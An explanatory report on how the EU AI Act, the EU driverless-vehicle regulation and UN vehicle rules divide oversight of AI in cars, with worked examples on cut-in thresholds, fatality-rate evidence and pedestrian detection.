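# EU and UN automated driving rules as the route for AI oversight in cars, and ACEA's positions on them

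## How cars are approved in Europe and where the AI Act stops

Before a new model of car can be sold in the European Union, a national authority must certify that it meets EU safety and environmental rules, a process called type-approval. Since 2024 the EU has also had a general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act, which places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Much of the AI that steers or brakes a modern car fits the Act's definition of high-risk, but the Act imposes very few obligations on car makers for those systems. The EU's legislators left the matter to vehicle law and instructed the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the detailed vehicle rules.

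Many of those detailed rules come from WP.29, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. It negotiates technical regulations in Geneva, and the EU applies many of them in its own approvals. ACEA, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, represents the large makers of cars, vans, trucks and buses to the EU institutions.

### How a car gets its approval

A car might have two AI functions. Lane assistance corrects the steering when the car drifts, while the driver stays in charge. A motorway pilot drives by itself for stretches and then hands control back. To get the car approved, the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of any one member state, such as the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands, with a file that describes the vehicle. A technical service, a testing organisation the authority has designated, checks the documents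 and tests sample vehicles against each legal act listed for that class of vehicle. If the results satisfy the authority, it issues the approval, and every other member state has to accept it without examining the model again. The manufacturer then supplies a certificate of conformity with each car it builds.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets out this procedure. Its Annex II lists the technical acts a vehicle must satisfy, and the Commission can update that list by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that amends or supplements the non-essential parts of a regulation. The regulation also lets the Commission test cars already on the road, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

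The substantive safety rules are in the General Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it requires features including autonomous emergency braking, emergency lane-keeping and, from July 2026, systems that warn distracted drivers. Article 11 covers automated vehicles and empowers the Commission to lay down technical specifications through implementing acts, which are secondary laws that set uniform conditions for applying a regulation. The Commission used this power in 2022 to adopt its rules on driverless systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

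### When a car's AI counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by someone other than the manufacturer, before it goes on sale. Type-approval is such a check, so Squire Patton Boggs treats safety AI in type-approved vehicles as high-risk.

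A component can qualify as a "safety component" if the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It can also qualify if its failure would endanger them, and many functions in a car meet this second condition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use lane assistance as an example. A manufacturer may present it as a comfort feature, but it is a safety component because unexpected steering can cause a collision. The draft also includes AI that monitors safety-related parts for wear. On that reasoning, a system that predicts when brake pads will fail would be a safety component, but one that only learns a driver's preferred cabin temperature would not. The classification is the same if the component is delivered as a software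 update.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation, performance optimisation or quality control. In June, before the text was final, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) thought the change could reduce the range of vehicle functions that count as high-risk and let manufacturers rely more on the hazard analyses they already carry out under car-industry safety standards such as ISO 26262. The change looks small for anything that moves the car, though, because paragraph 1b brings back every system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The Commission's lane-assistance example is based on that criterion.

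### Which parts of the Act then apply

For most products, high-risk status means that all of Chapter III of the Act applies, including the technical requirements for the system (Section 2) and the obligations of the companies that supply and use it (Section 3). Whether the whole chapter applies depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's own law. Section A covers toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment and other products under the EU's standard model of product law, the New Legislative Framework. Section B covers sectors with their own approval regimes: civil aviation, rail, marine equipment, tractors, motorcycles, and the vehicles covered by the two regulations described above.

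Under the amended Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 60a covers road tests and similar trials. Articles 102 to 109 insert sentences into the sectoral laws, and Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer bodies can enforce through collective actions. Article 111 is a transitional rule, and Article 112 sets out a programme of reviews. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision, will also apply, but only once vehicle law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

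So the AI Act does not require the maker of the lane assistance to run a quality management system for it, register it, affix a CE marking or report serious incidents, though vehicle law may well impose comparable duties. The AI Act's fines, which for most breaches run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, do not apply to the maker either, because the list in Article 2(2) does not include the article on penalties.

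The AI Act's remaining provisions for cars add one paragraph to each of two vehicle regulations. Article 107, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, adds a paragraph to Article 5 of Regulation 2018/858. It concerns the delegated acts by which the Commission updates the list of technical requirements for type-approval. Article 109, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 109* page, adds a paragraph to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation. It concerns the implementing acts on automated vehicles. Under both paragraphs, when the Commission adopts such an act for AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account".

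The reason for this roundabout method is in the Act's preamble. Under *Recital 49*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must act on the basis of each sector's technical and regulatory specificities, "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms". In practice, the approval authority and its technical service remain responsible for approving the car, and no AI authority reviews the lane assistance separately.

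### The requirements themselves

Section 2 of Chapter III consists of eight articles.

- Article 8: high-risk systems must comply with the rest of the section, in light of their intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: the provider runs a risk management process over the system's whole life and tests against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.
- Article 10: the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider has to look for harmful bias.
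- Article 11: the provider draws up technical documentation before sale and keeps it current.
- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 13: users receive instructions that cover the system's capabilities, accuracy and known limits.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system while it runs, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
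- Article 15: the system must reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to tampered training data and to inputs designed to fool the model.

Some of these requirements would need rewriting to make sense for a car. Articles 13 and 14 deal with the relation between a provider and a "deployer", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as most motorists do. A stop button also carries different risks in a car than in a factory, because an abrupt halt in the middle lane of a motorway may be the most dangerous thing the car could do. The case for adapting the requirements to vehicles is therefore fairly strong, regardless of any wish to spare the industry.

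### What "taken into account" obliges the Commission to do

The phrase requires the Commission to consider Articles 8 to 15, but not to copy them into vehicle law. The Commission could hardly defend an act on an automated driving system if it had never looked at them. Beyond that, it has wide discretion. It can adopt a requirement as it stands, adapt it for cars, or conclude that existing vehicle rules are already sufficient.

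The treatment of machinery makes it clearer how wide that discretion is. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, which gives industrial robots the same formal status as cars. But they set much firmer terms for machinery. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Those acts must reflect the relevant parts of Section 2 and the AI Act's articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

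The sentences for cars contain no duty to adopt anything, no standard of equivalence and no date. They also cover less. As Taylor Wessing points out, they refer to Section 2 of Chapter III but not to Section 3, which sets out the obligations of providers and deployers. Because the same legislators wrote both sets of provisions into the current law, a court comparing them would have trouble finding an implied duty to incorporate in the weaker provisions for cars.

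Legislators seem to expect incorporation anyway. Recital 27 of the Omnibus states that the Section B laws will take in corresponding requirements "in due course". Squire Patton Boggs considers it very likely that type-approval rules will align with the AI Act, and advises car businesses to prepare for the requirements now. The advice is sensible and the forecast is probably sound, but incorporation is not guaranteed, because recitals help courts interpret a law without creating obligations of their own.

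The two sentences are also limited by the provisions they are attached to. Article 109 covers implementing acts under Article 11(2) of the General Safety Regulation, the provision on automated vehicles. That includes the motorway pilot but not lane assistance, which the driver supervises continuously. The regulation deals with lane-keeping, emergency braking, distraction warnings and similar features in Articles 6 and 7, to which the AI Act adds nothing. For those features, only Article 107 is relevant, and it applies when the Commission changes the list of technical acts in Regulation 2018/858. Lane assistance, the Commission's own example of a high-risk system in a car, therefore falls largely outside the more specific of the two duties. Recital 49 refers more broadly to "any relevant delegated or implementing acts", but the operative text is narrower.

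In the Omnibus, the legislators dealt with a similar gap in aviation by adding the duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. They described this as a technical correction to make sure that the high-risk requirements were fully covered. They made no such correction for cars, and it is hard to tell from the text whether that was a choice or an oversight.

If the Commission did nothing, legal remedies would be limited. Member states and the other EU institutions can sue it before the Court of Justice for failing to act, but they must show that it had a duty to act, and a sentence that begins "when adopting" does not create one. Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation does instruct the Commission to make rules for automated vehicles, but the Commission did so in 2022, and the AI Act does not oblige it to reopen those rules.

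A new or amending act that ignored the requirements would be easier to challenge. A member state, the Parliament or the Council could ask the Court of Justice within two months to annul it because the Commission had skipped a mandatory consideration. The claim would probably fail if a written record showed that the Commission had examined Articles 8 to 15 and judged them covered. An injured cyclist or a road-safety charity would rarely have standing to bring such a case directly, but a national court hearing another dispute could ask the Court of Justice whether the act is valid. The complaints procedure in Article 85 of the AI Act does not apply, because Article 2(2) does not list it. Collective actions by consumer bodies do not help much either, because Articles 8 to 15 do not bind manufacturers, who therefore cannot infringe them.

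Political control is more practical. The Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act. Member states vote on implementing acts in committee, and the Parliament can object to these acts but cannot block them.

### What the Omnibus changed and what happens in August 2028

The Omnibus did not change the basic arrangement for cars. Apart from the new definition of a safety component, its main addition for Section B is Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions. Member states may allow companies to test high-risk AI in Section B products outside a sandbox, to check whether the systems conform to Articles 8 to 15. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require companies to agree a test plan with the competent authority. The tests must also comply with the vehicle rules. The provision is slightly odd because car makers would be testing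 their systems against requirements that do not yet bind them, but the results could give the Commission evidence about which requirements suit vehicles.

The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together. The request covers both Section A and Section B of the annex, so vehicle AI may get common technical standards before binding requirements.

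Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force, six days earlier than under the original timetable. Since then, the Commission has had to take Articles 8 to 15 into account whenever it adopts a relevant act. This duty applies even before a car's AI can be formally classified as high-risk, because the inserted sentences depend only on the definition of a safety component, which already applies.

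The high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products start to apply on 2 August 2028, a year later than the legislators first planned. From then, makers of AI-controlled lifts and medical devices must comply directly with Chapter III. For car makers, Article 6(1) begins to apply that day, but it has little practical effect because Article 2(2) excludes cars from the rest of the chapter, including the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The Commission must have new rules for machinery in place by then, but not for vehicles. A car type-approved the next day will have to meet whatever AI requirements vehicle law contains at that point.

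### Other AI in the car

The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). AI in the car that is not a safety component falls outside the exemption, and the rest of the Act applies to it as usual. The Act can therefore apply more directly to a car's voice assistant than to the system that steers the car.

A voice assistant that plays music or finds a restaurant is unlikely to be high-risk, but Article 50's transparency rules apply to it. People must know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and providers of systems that generate synthetic speech generally have to mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form. For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, providers had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.

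Annex III of the Act, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes emotion recognition, meaning AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. A camera system that detects signs of anger in a driver's face and changes the lighting to calm her would fit that description. From 2 December 2027 its provider would in principle have to meet Articles 8 to 15 and the provider obligations directly. A drowsiness warning would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion. Article 5 already bans AI that infers the emotions of people at work, including delivery van and lorry drivers, except for medical or safety reasons.

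It is harder to tell which rules apply when one system is both a safety component and an Annex III system, for instance if it detects rage and limits the car's speed in response. Read literally, Article 2(2) would exempt the system because it is a safety component in a Section B product. Squire Patton Boggs thinks the Act's provisions might still apply directly if the system also falls under Annex III. In the Omnibus, legislators settled which assessment procedure to follow when Annex III overlaps with Section A, but they did not address the overlap with Section B.

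Squire Patton Boggs, writing in 2025, identified two more ways the Act could apply directly to vehicle technology. AI in a car could come under the critical infrastructure heading of Annex III if it works as a safety component in managing road traffic, for example by exchanging instructions with a "smart" road. Some car parts are also radio equipment, which belongs to Section A. The Omnibus has since narrowed the radio route. If a product needs third-party assessment solely because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference, that assessment no longer counts towards high-risk status.

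## What the EU requires of a driverless system before approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's most detailed rules on AI that drives. It sets the conditions for approving an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. The regulation addresses many of the same issues as the AI Act, although the Commission adopted it almost two years earlier and the text mentions learning algorithms only once.

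The regulation applies only to fully automated vehicles. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the General Safety Regulation, defines these as vehicles that move "without any driver supervision". Lane assistance and the motorway pilot fall outside this definition because both still need a driver. UN Regulation 157 covers the motorway pilot.

The regulation permits a driverless vehicle to carry people or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does in a city district, to run "hub-to-hub" on a fixed route, such as a lorry shuttling between two depots, or to park itself ("automated valet parking"). None of these uses covers a private car that drives its owner anywhere. "Dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can also be driven by hand, are eligible, but they may change modes only at a standstill.

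Even after approval, member states keep the right to decide where driverless vehicles may operate. The certificate lists the countries for which the manufacturer has declared that the system has been assessed against local traffic rules.

### How the vehicle must drive

The manufacturer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. The ADS must detect when it is reaching the edge of that domain and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop in the safest available place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It must do the same after a serious failure.

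Most of the performance requirements in Annex II are general. The ADS must obey the traffic rules, keep a safe distance and respond to roadworks, police officers and ambulances. In an unavoidable collision, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or prioritise the people inside the vehicle over those outside.

Annex III adds numbers for particular situations. When another road user cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

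v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the braking the vehicle can apply, ρ its reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the threshold is 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers it rises to 3.63 seconds, because the regulation assumes much gentler braking. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

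In town and on rural roads, an ADS driving at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the ADS only has to cut the impact speed by 20 km/h. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit someone at 30 km/h when they step out from behind a van, and still meet this requirement. But it also has a general duty to drive at a safe speed and anticipate hidden pedestrians.

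### From application to certificate

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes by which it controls risk from design to decommissioning. The approval authority or its technical service checks that the processes exist, that staff follow them and that the company audits itself regularly. The certificate lasts for up to three years. If it lapses or the authority withdraws it, the approval of vehicles that depend on it is also at risk. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* extended the manufacturer's responsibility, which already covered its suppliers' processes, to those of any organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the system.

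The application itself comes in three parts:

- an information document, which summarises the system and becomes part of the approval;
- a formal documentation package, which the authority must keep available for ten years after production ends;
- confidential analysis, which stays with the manufacturer but is open to inspection.

The package must list every variable the ADS senses and describe how each one affects its behaviour. This requirement suits a braking controller, but it is much less clear what a good description would look like for a large neural network that works from camera images.

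The main part of the file is the safety concept, which describes the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, both when a part fails and when everything works as designed but the system misreads the scene. The manufacturer must trace possible hazards back to the design, and design weaknesses forward to possible hazards. Its analysis must cover risks including misuse, cyberattacks, lost connections and mistakes by remote staff. Assessors must be competent in the car industry's main safety standards, but the regulation does not require expertise in machine learning.

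The authority then judges whether the manufacturer's evidence is correct and complete, partly by testing a sample of it, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The manufacturer does most of the work of proving safety, and the quality of the approval depends heavily on which samples the authority picks.

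### Track tests, road tests and simulation

The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that are relevant to the vehicle's operating domain. On the track, the vehicle must stay in its lane for at least five minutes, stop for a stationary motorcycle and give way to a cyclist on its inside during a right turn. It must also not brake hard for harmless objects such as a manhole cover. Testers simulate faults in individual components to see how the system responds. Road tests cover junctions, roundabouts, temporary roadworks and national traffic rules.

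The authority chooses which combinations of speed, road curvature and target position to test, which makes it harder to tune a system to a known test. It can also add scenarios. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the vehicle remains under safe control.

Simulation is often the practical way to do that, but the regulation does not allow it to replace the required physical tests. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulator is credible by checking the code for errors, estimating the numerical error, finding which inputs affect the result most and comparing simulated runs with real ones. It must then carry the remaining uncertainty through to the results and add safety margins where needed. The authority can check the whole toolchain against physical tests.

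### Remote operators, recorded data and reports after sale

A remote intervention operator may monitor the vehicle but may not drive it. The operator can activate or deactivate the ADS, order a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The vehicle needs cameras and an audiovisual link for this.

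All of this applies only if the manufacturer has made a remote operator part of its safety concept, which is optional. Passengers must always have a way to request a stop, but that requirement has no effect in a delivery vehicle that carries no passengers.

The ADS must record 17 kinds of event, including emergency manoeuvres, collisions, system failures and requests to the remote operator. Each record includes the time, position and software version, and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct the sequence of events, but they may struggle to find out why the system failed to detect something, because the regulation does not require the ADS to keep the camera images or other sensor data used to make a decision.

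Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must notify authorities and the Commission "without delay" of critical occurrences. These are collisions with the ADS engaged that injure someone seriously enough to need medical help, set off an airbag or cause damage above a threshold the regulation does not set. The manufacturer has one month to report other serious problems that it needs to remedy, such as driving outside the permitted domain. It must also show in a yearly report that the system performs as well as it did at approval. The granting authority shares this report with other authorities and the Commission, but nobody has to publish it.

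### How safe is safe enough

The regulation requires the absence of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job in comparable conditions. A footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

That figure is very hard to verify on the road. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 4,000 hours a year (about eleven hours a day), would drive 6 million hours a year. At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the expected number of deaths would be 0.6 a year. A year without a death would be more likely than not, so it would be weak evidence that the true rate was that low.

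Showing with 95% confidence that the true death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 30 million hours without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). At r = 10⁻⁷, that chance falls to 5% when T is about 3 / 10⁻⁷. The fleet would need five years to reach this total, or about three if the manufacturer added another 1,500 vehicles every year.

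A single death in those 30 million hours would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. A system twice as safe as the criterion requires would have a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but manufacturers often update their software. No company could produce this evidence before approval, so companies have to show safety by other methods.

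*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the Joint Research Centre's guidance (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), also treats the number in the footnote as "merely one example" and accepts other measures, including injuries, collisions or deaths per kilometre. It suggests comparing robotaxis with taxis and hub-to-hub vehicles with trucks. It also warns that a manufacturer may need a target stricter than the average accident rate, because the average includes bad drivers and the regulation refers to competent and careful ones. Where good data are lacking, it allows expert judgement. The guidance is voluntary, and the manufacturer chooses the criterion, comparison and method, but the authority must agree.

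Ciuffo and colleagues outline three ways to build the case. A manufacturer can simulate many scenarios and weight the results by how often each occurs in real traffic. It can replay recorded journeys with the current software. Or it can break a rare failure into several more common ones and measure each separately. Suppose a collision happens only if the camera and the radar both miss an obstacle, and each misses one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. Confirming each sensor's rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, while confirming the pair's rate directly takes about 300 million without a joint miss. The shorter test works only if the misses are independent, and heavy rain or an unusual object could make both sensors miss at once.

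### Comparison with the AI Act

The table sets these rules against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

| AI Act requirement | Closest provision in Regulation 2022/1426 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Hazard analysis, audited safety management system, acceptance criteria and monitoring over the vehicle's life | Matched for physical safety |
| Article 10, data governance | No rules on training data; the quality rules concern data used to validate simulations | Absent |
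| Article 11, technical documentation | Three-part file covering design, safety concept and test results | Matched, except for training data |
| Article 12, logging | Automatic recording of 17 kinds of event | Matched |
| Article 13, transparency | Operating manual with functions, restrictions and instructions for failures; no duty to state accuracy | Partly matched |
| Article 14, human oversight | Stop request for passengers; remote operator only if the safety concept includes one | Partly matched |
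| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Driving scenarios, fault tests, sensor robustness and UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity; no specific rule on poisoned training data | Partly matched |

On several points the vehicle rules are more demanding than the AI Act. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, while the vehicle regulation states the speeds at which a car must avoid a pedestrian and requires someone other than the manufacturer to check that it does. The vehicle rules are less demanding about how developers build the model. For example, if a system continues to learn after sale, the AI Act requires its provider to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs distort later learning, while the vehicle regulation only requires the manufacturer to document the data processing.

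The partial match on human oversight is the easiest to defend. A remote operator on a delayed video link may misjudge when to brake, so copying Article 14 word for word could make a vehicle less safe. Leaving out training data is harder to justify.

### A detector that has seen few children

Suppose a supplier trains a pedestrian detector on a million images of people, of which only 5,000 show children. The detector recognises adults almost perfectly but misses one child in 200.

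Under Article 10, the provider would have to examine whether the images sufficiently represent the people the vehicle will meet. It would need to know how many show small children, children running, or children partly hidden by parked cars, and whether the set includes scenes at dusk and in rain. It would also have to look for biases that could endanger people and deal with any gaps. The provider should find the shortage of children in that review, before anyone tests a car.

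The vehicle regulation instead sets a requirement for the outcome, which is that the car must not hit the pedestrian. The required track tests use a "pedestrian target" of unspecified size. Manufacturers may take guidance from the consumer crash-test programme Euro NCAP, which uses a child dummy, and the authority can request extra scenarios. But a detector that misses one child in 200 would pass ten runs with a child dummy 95% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below that level would take about 600 runs without a miss. Simulation can provide that many runs if the simulated children are similar enough to real ones for the detector, which is itself a question about data.

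The duty to avoid a pedestrian also ends when the pedestrian moves faster than 5 km/h, as a running child easily does. Above that speed, the ADS may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity, if it can no longer avoid it and the manufacturer shows that the switch improves safety.

The regulation explicitly mentions children only in its valet parking rules, which call for special attention to "children and prams". An assessor could still ask about the training images, and a good one probably would, because the safety concept must deal with wrong comprehension of the surroundings. The regulation leaves that review to the assessor, whereas Article 10 would make it compulsory. Neither approach is enough by itself, since a detector trained on balanced data can still fail on the road.

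### The limit on numbers and the 2026 amendments

Until 2026, manufacturers could sell driverless vehicles only in small series, of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year in the EU. In return, they were exempt from certain other approval rules. DG GROW's *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a presentation by the Commission's industry department, shows no such limit for motorway lane keeping or driver assistance.

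The Commission originally planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In a May 2025 answer to a parliamentary question, the European Commission (2025) said it planned to adopt them for valet parking in 2025 and for the other uses by 2026. The valet parking rules took until 2026 and needed two acts.

Implementing Regulation 2026/481, adopted on 3 March 2026, supplied the technical rules. It limits a self-parking vehicle to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. Testers cover its sensors, cut its wireless connection and place an object at points such as the top and bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The authority should look closely at that choice, because a test with a dummy the size of a ten-year-old would reveal little about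 how the system responds to a toddler.

The second act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), was adopted on 23 March and published on 2 June. It added valet parking to the systems that manufacturers can fit to vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Neither act lifts the limit for robotaxis, shuttles or hub-to-hub vehicles.

Part of the difficulty is that some rules were written for vehicles with a driver. The European Commission said it could release valet parking because new UN steering and braking requirements now covered dual-mode vehicles, which keep their driver's controls. Those requirements do not obviously help a shuttle with no driver's seat.

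Implementing Regulation 2026/481 does not mention the AI Act. Neither do the recitals or articles of Delegated Regulation 2026/1188, although it amends the list to which one of the AI Act's two vehicle provisions refers. These omissions are weak evidence of how the Commission will treat its duty to consider the AI Act, because it adopted both regulations about four months before that duty began to apply. It may have considered the AI Act voluntarily without recording it.

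Lifting the limit for robotaxis will be a better test. If the Commission again sets the technical rules in an implementing act and the list in a delegated act, it will have to take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into account in both. Those articles include requirements on training data, which the current regulation lacks.

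## The UN rules on lane keeping, cybersecurity and automated driving

The Commission wrote the EU's driverless rules itself. Most other rules on driving software in European cars are UN rules, which the EU has to agree in Geneva with countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom.

### From a Geneva draft to an EU requirement

GRVA, a working party of WP.29, drafts the UN rules on automated and connected vehicles. Most of its members are government regulators and technical specialists, but industry associations, researchers and campaign groups can attend and submit papers. WP.29 votes on the finished drafts at its meetings in March, June and November.

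WP.29 works under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, it adopts UN regulations by qualified majority, and the countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals under it. Under a 1998 agreement, it adopts global technical regulations by consensus, and each country then decides how to put them into national law. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, belongs only to the 1998 agreement.

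Before each WP.29 meeting, the Commission proposes how the EU should vote and the Council of the EU decides. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) for the June 2026 meeting came about three weeks before the vote. It covered three new UN regulations, a new global technical regulation and amendments to around 90 existing regulations. A UN regulation adopted by WP.29 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The EU then publishes it in its Official Journal.

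Regulation 2018/858 brings UN regulations into EU type-approval, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. The annexes to the General Safety Regulation list many of the compulsory ones. The Commission updates these lists by delegated act.

The duty to take the AI Act into account covers only part of that last step. Article 109 does not apply, because neither a UN regulation nor the Council's decision on how to vote is a Commission implementing act. Article 107 applies if the Commission adds a UN regulation on AI safety components to the list in Regulation 2018/858. If the Commission instead amends the annexes to the General Safety Regulation, the wording of both articles leaves that amendment outside their scope.

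By that stage the UN text is final. The Commission can list it, leave it out or write an EU rule to go with it. But extra EU conditions for a system that already has UN approval would be hard to reconcile with the promise to accept other countries' approvals. A requirement on training data would have a better chance if EU negotiators proposed it while GRVA was still drafting, but the AI Act does not oblige them to do so. The Commission's explanatory memorandum for the June 2026 vote cites safety, automation and competitiveness but not the AI Act, although the duty only began eight weeks later.

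### Regulation 157 and the motorway pilot

UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts WP.29. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, such as the motorway pilot. These systems may drive only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force since January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to traffic jams. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. To drive faster than 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, so that it doesn't have to stop in a fast lane.

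The driver can do other things while the system drives but must be ready to take over. If the car is approaching its exit, or meets roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system asks the driver to take back control (a "transition demand"). Any film or game on the car's own screen must then stop at once. If the driver does not respond, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop. The driver can override the system at any time.

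The regulation is most precise about vehicles that cut in. Its test has the same form as the one for driverless cars, with the same assumed braking of 6 m/s² but a delay of 0.35 seconds instead of 0.25. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The clock starts when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Braking away the closing speed uses up v²/12 metres of the gap, and a delay of 0.35 seconds uses up another 0.35v metres. Dividing the total by v gives the threshold.

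Suppose the car is travelling at 108 km/h and a lorry moves in front of it at 72 km/h. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the lorry cuts in 15 metres ahead, the system must avoid hitting it. If it cuts in 10 metres ahead, this requirement does not apply, although the car could still avoid the collision by braking at about 7.7 m/s², which many cars can do on a dry road. A general clause partly covers such cases by requiring the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

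The requirement also assumes that the lorry keeps a steady speed and, as in the driverless rules, that it was visible for long enough before cutting in. Outside these conditions the system must still try to reduce the risk and may not simply switch itself off. For a driverless car, the threshold in this example would be 1.08 seconds.

The definitions in Regulation 157 have no separate category for AI. They describe software as "digital data and instructions", which would include the learned values in a neural network. The cut-in requirement is therefore the same whether engineers wrote the braking rule by hand or trained a network to brake.

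UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. The June 2026 package included amendments on manoeuvres that the system initiates. On motorways, the system may perform them without asking the driver to hold the wheel. This may feel much like a motorway pilot to the driver, who still has to watch the road.

### Regulation 155 and attacks on learned models

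UN Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to identify and control the risk of attack. The authority or its technical service assesses these processes, which must cover development, production, suppliers and cars already on the road. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each new vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, add protections and test them. It also reports its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024.

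Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including break-ins to company servers, fake messages to the vehicle, tampered updates and manipulated vehicle code. The list, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, does not include poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool a model, both of which Article 15 of the AI Act lists as attacks on learned models.

Some entries on the list resemble attacks on AI. One concerns manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign has a similar effect, though the attacker never touches the car. No entry is as close to the poisoning of training data. An attacker could corrupt training images at a labelling company years before production, and the finished software would still pass every check that it came from the manufacturer.

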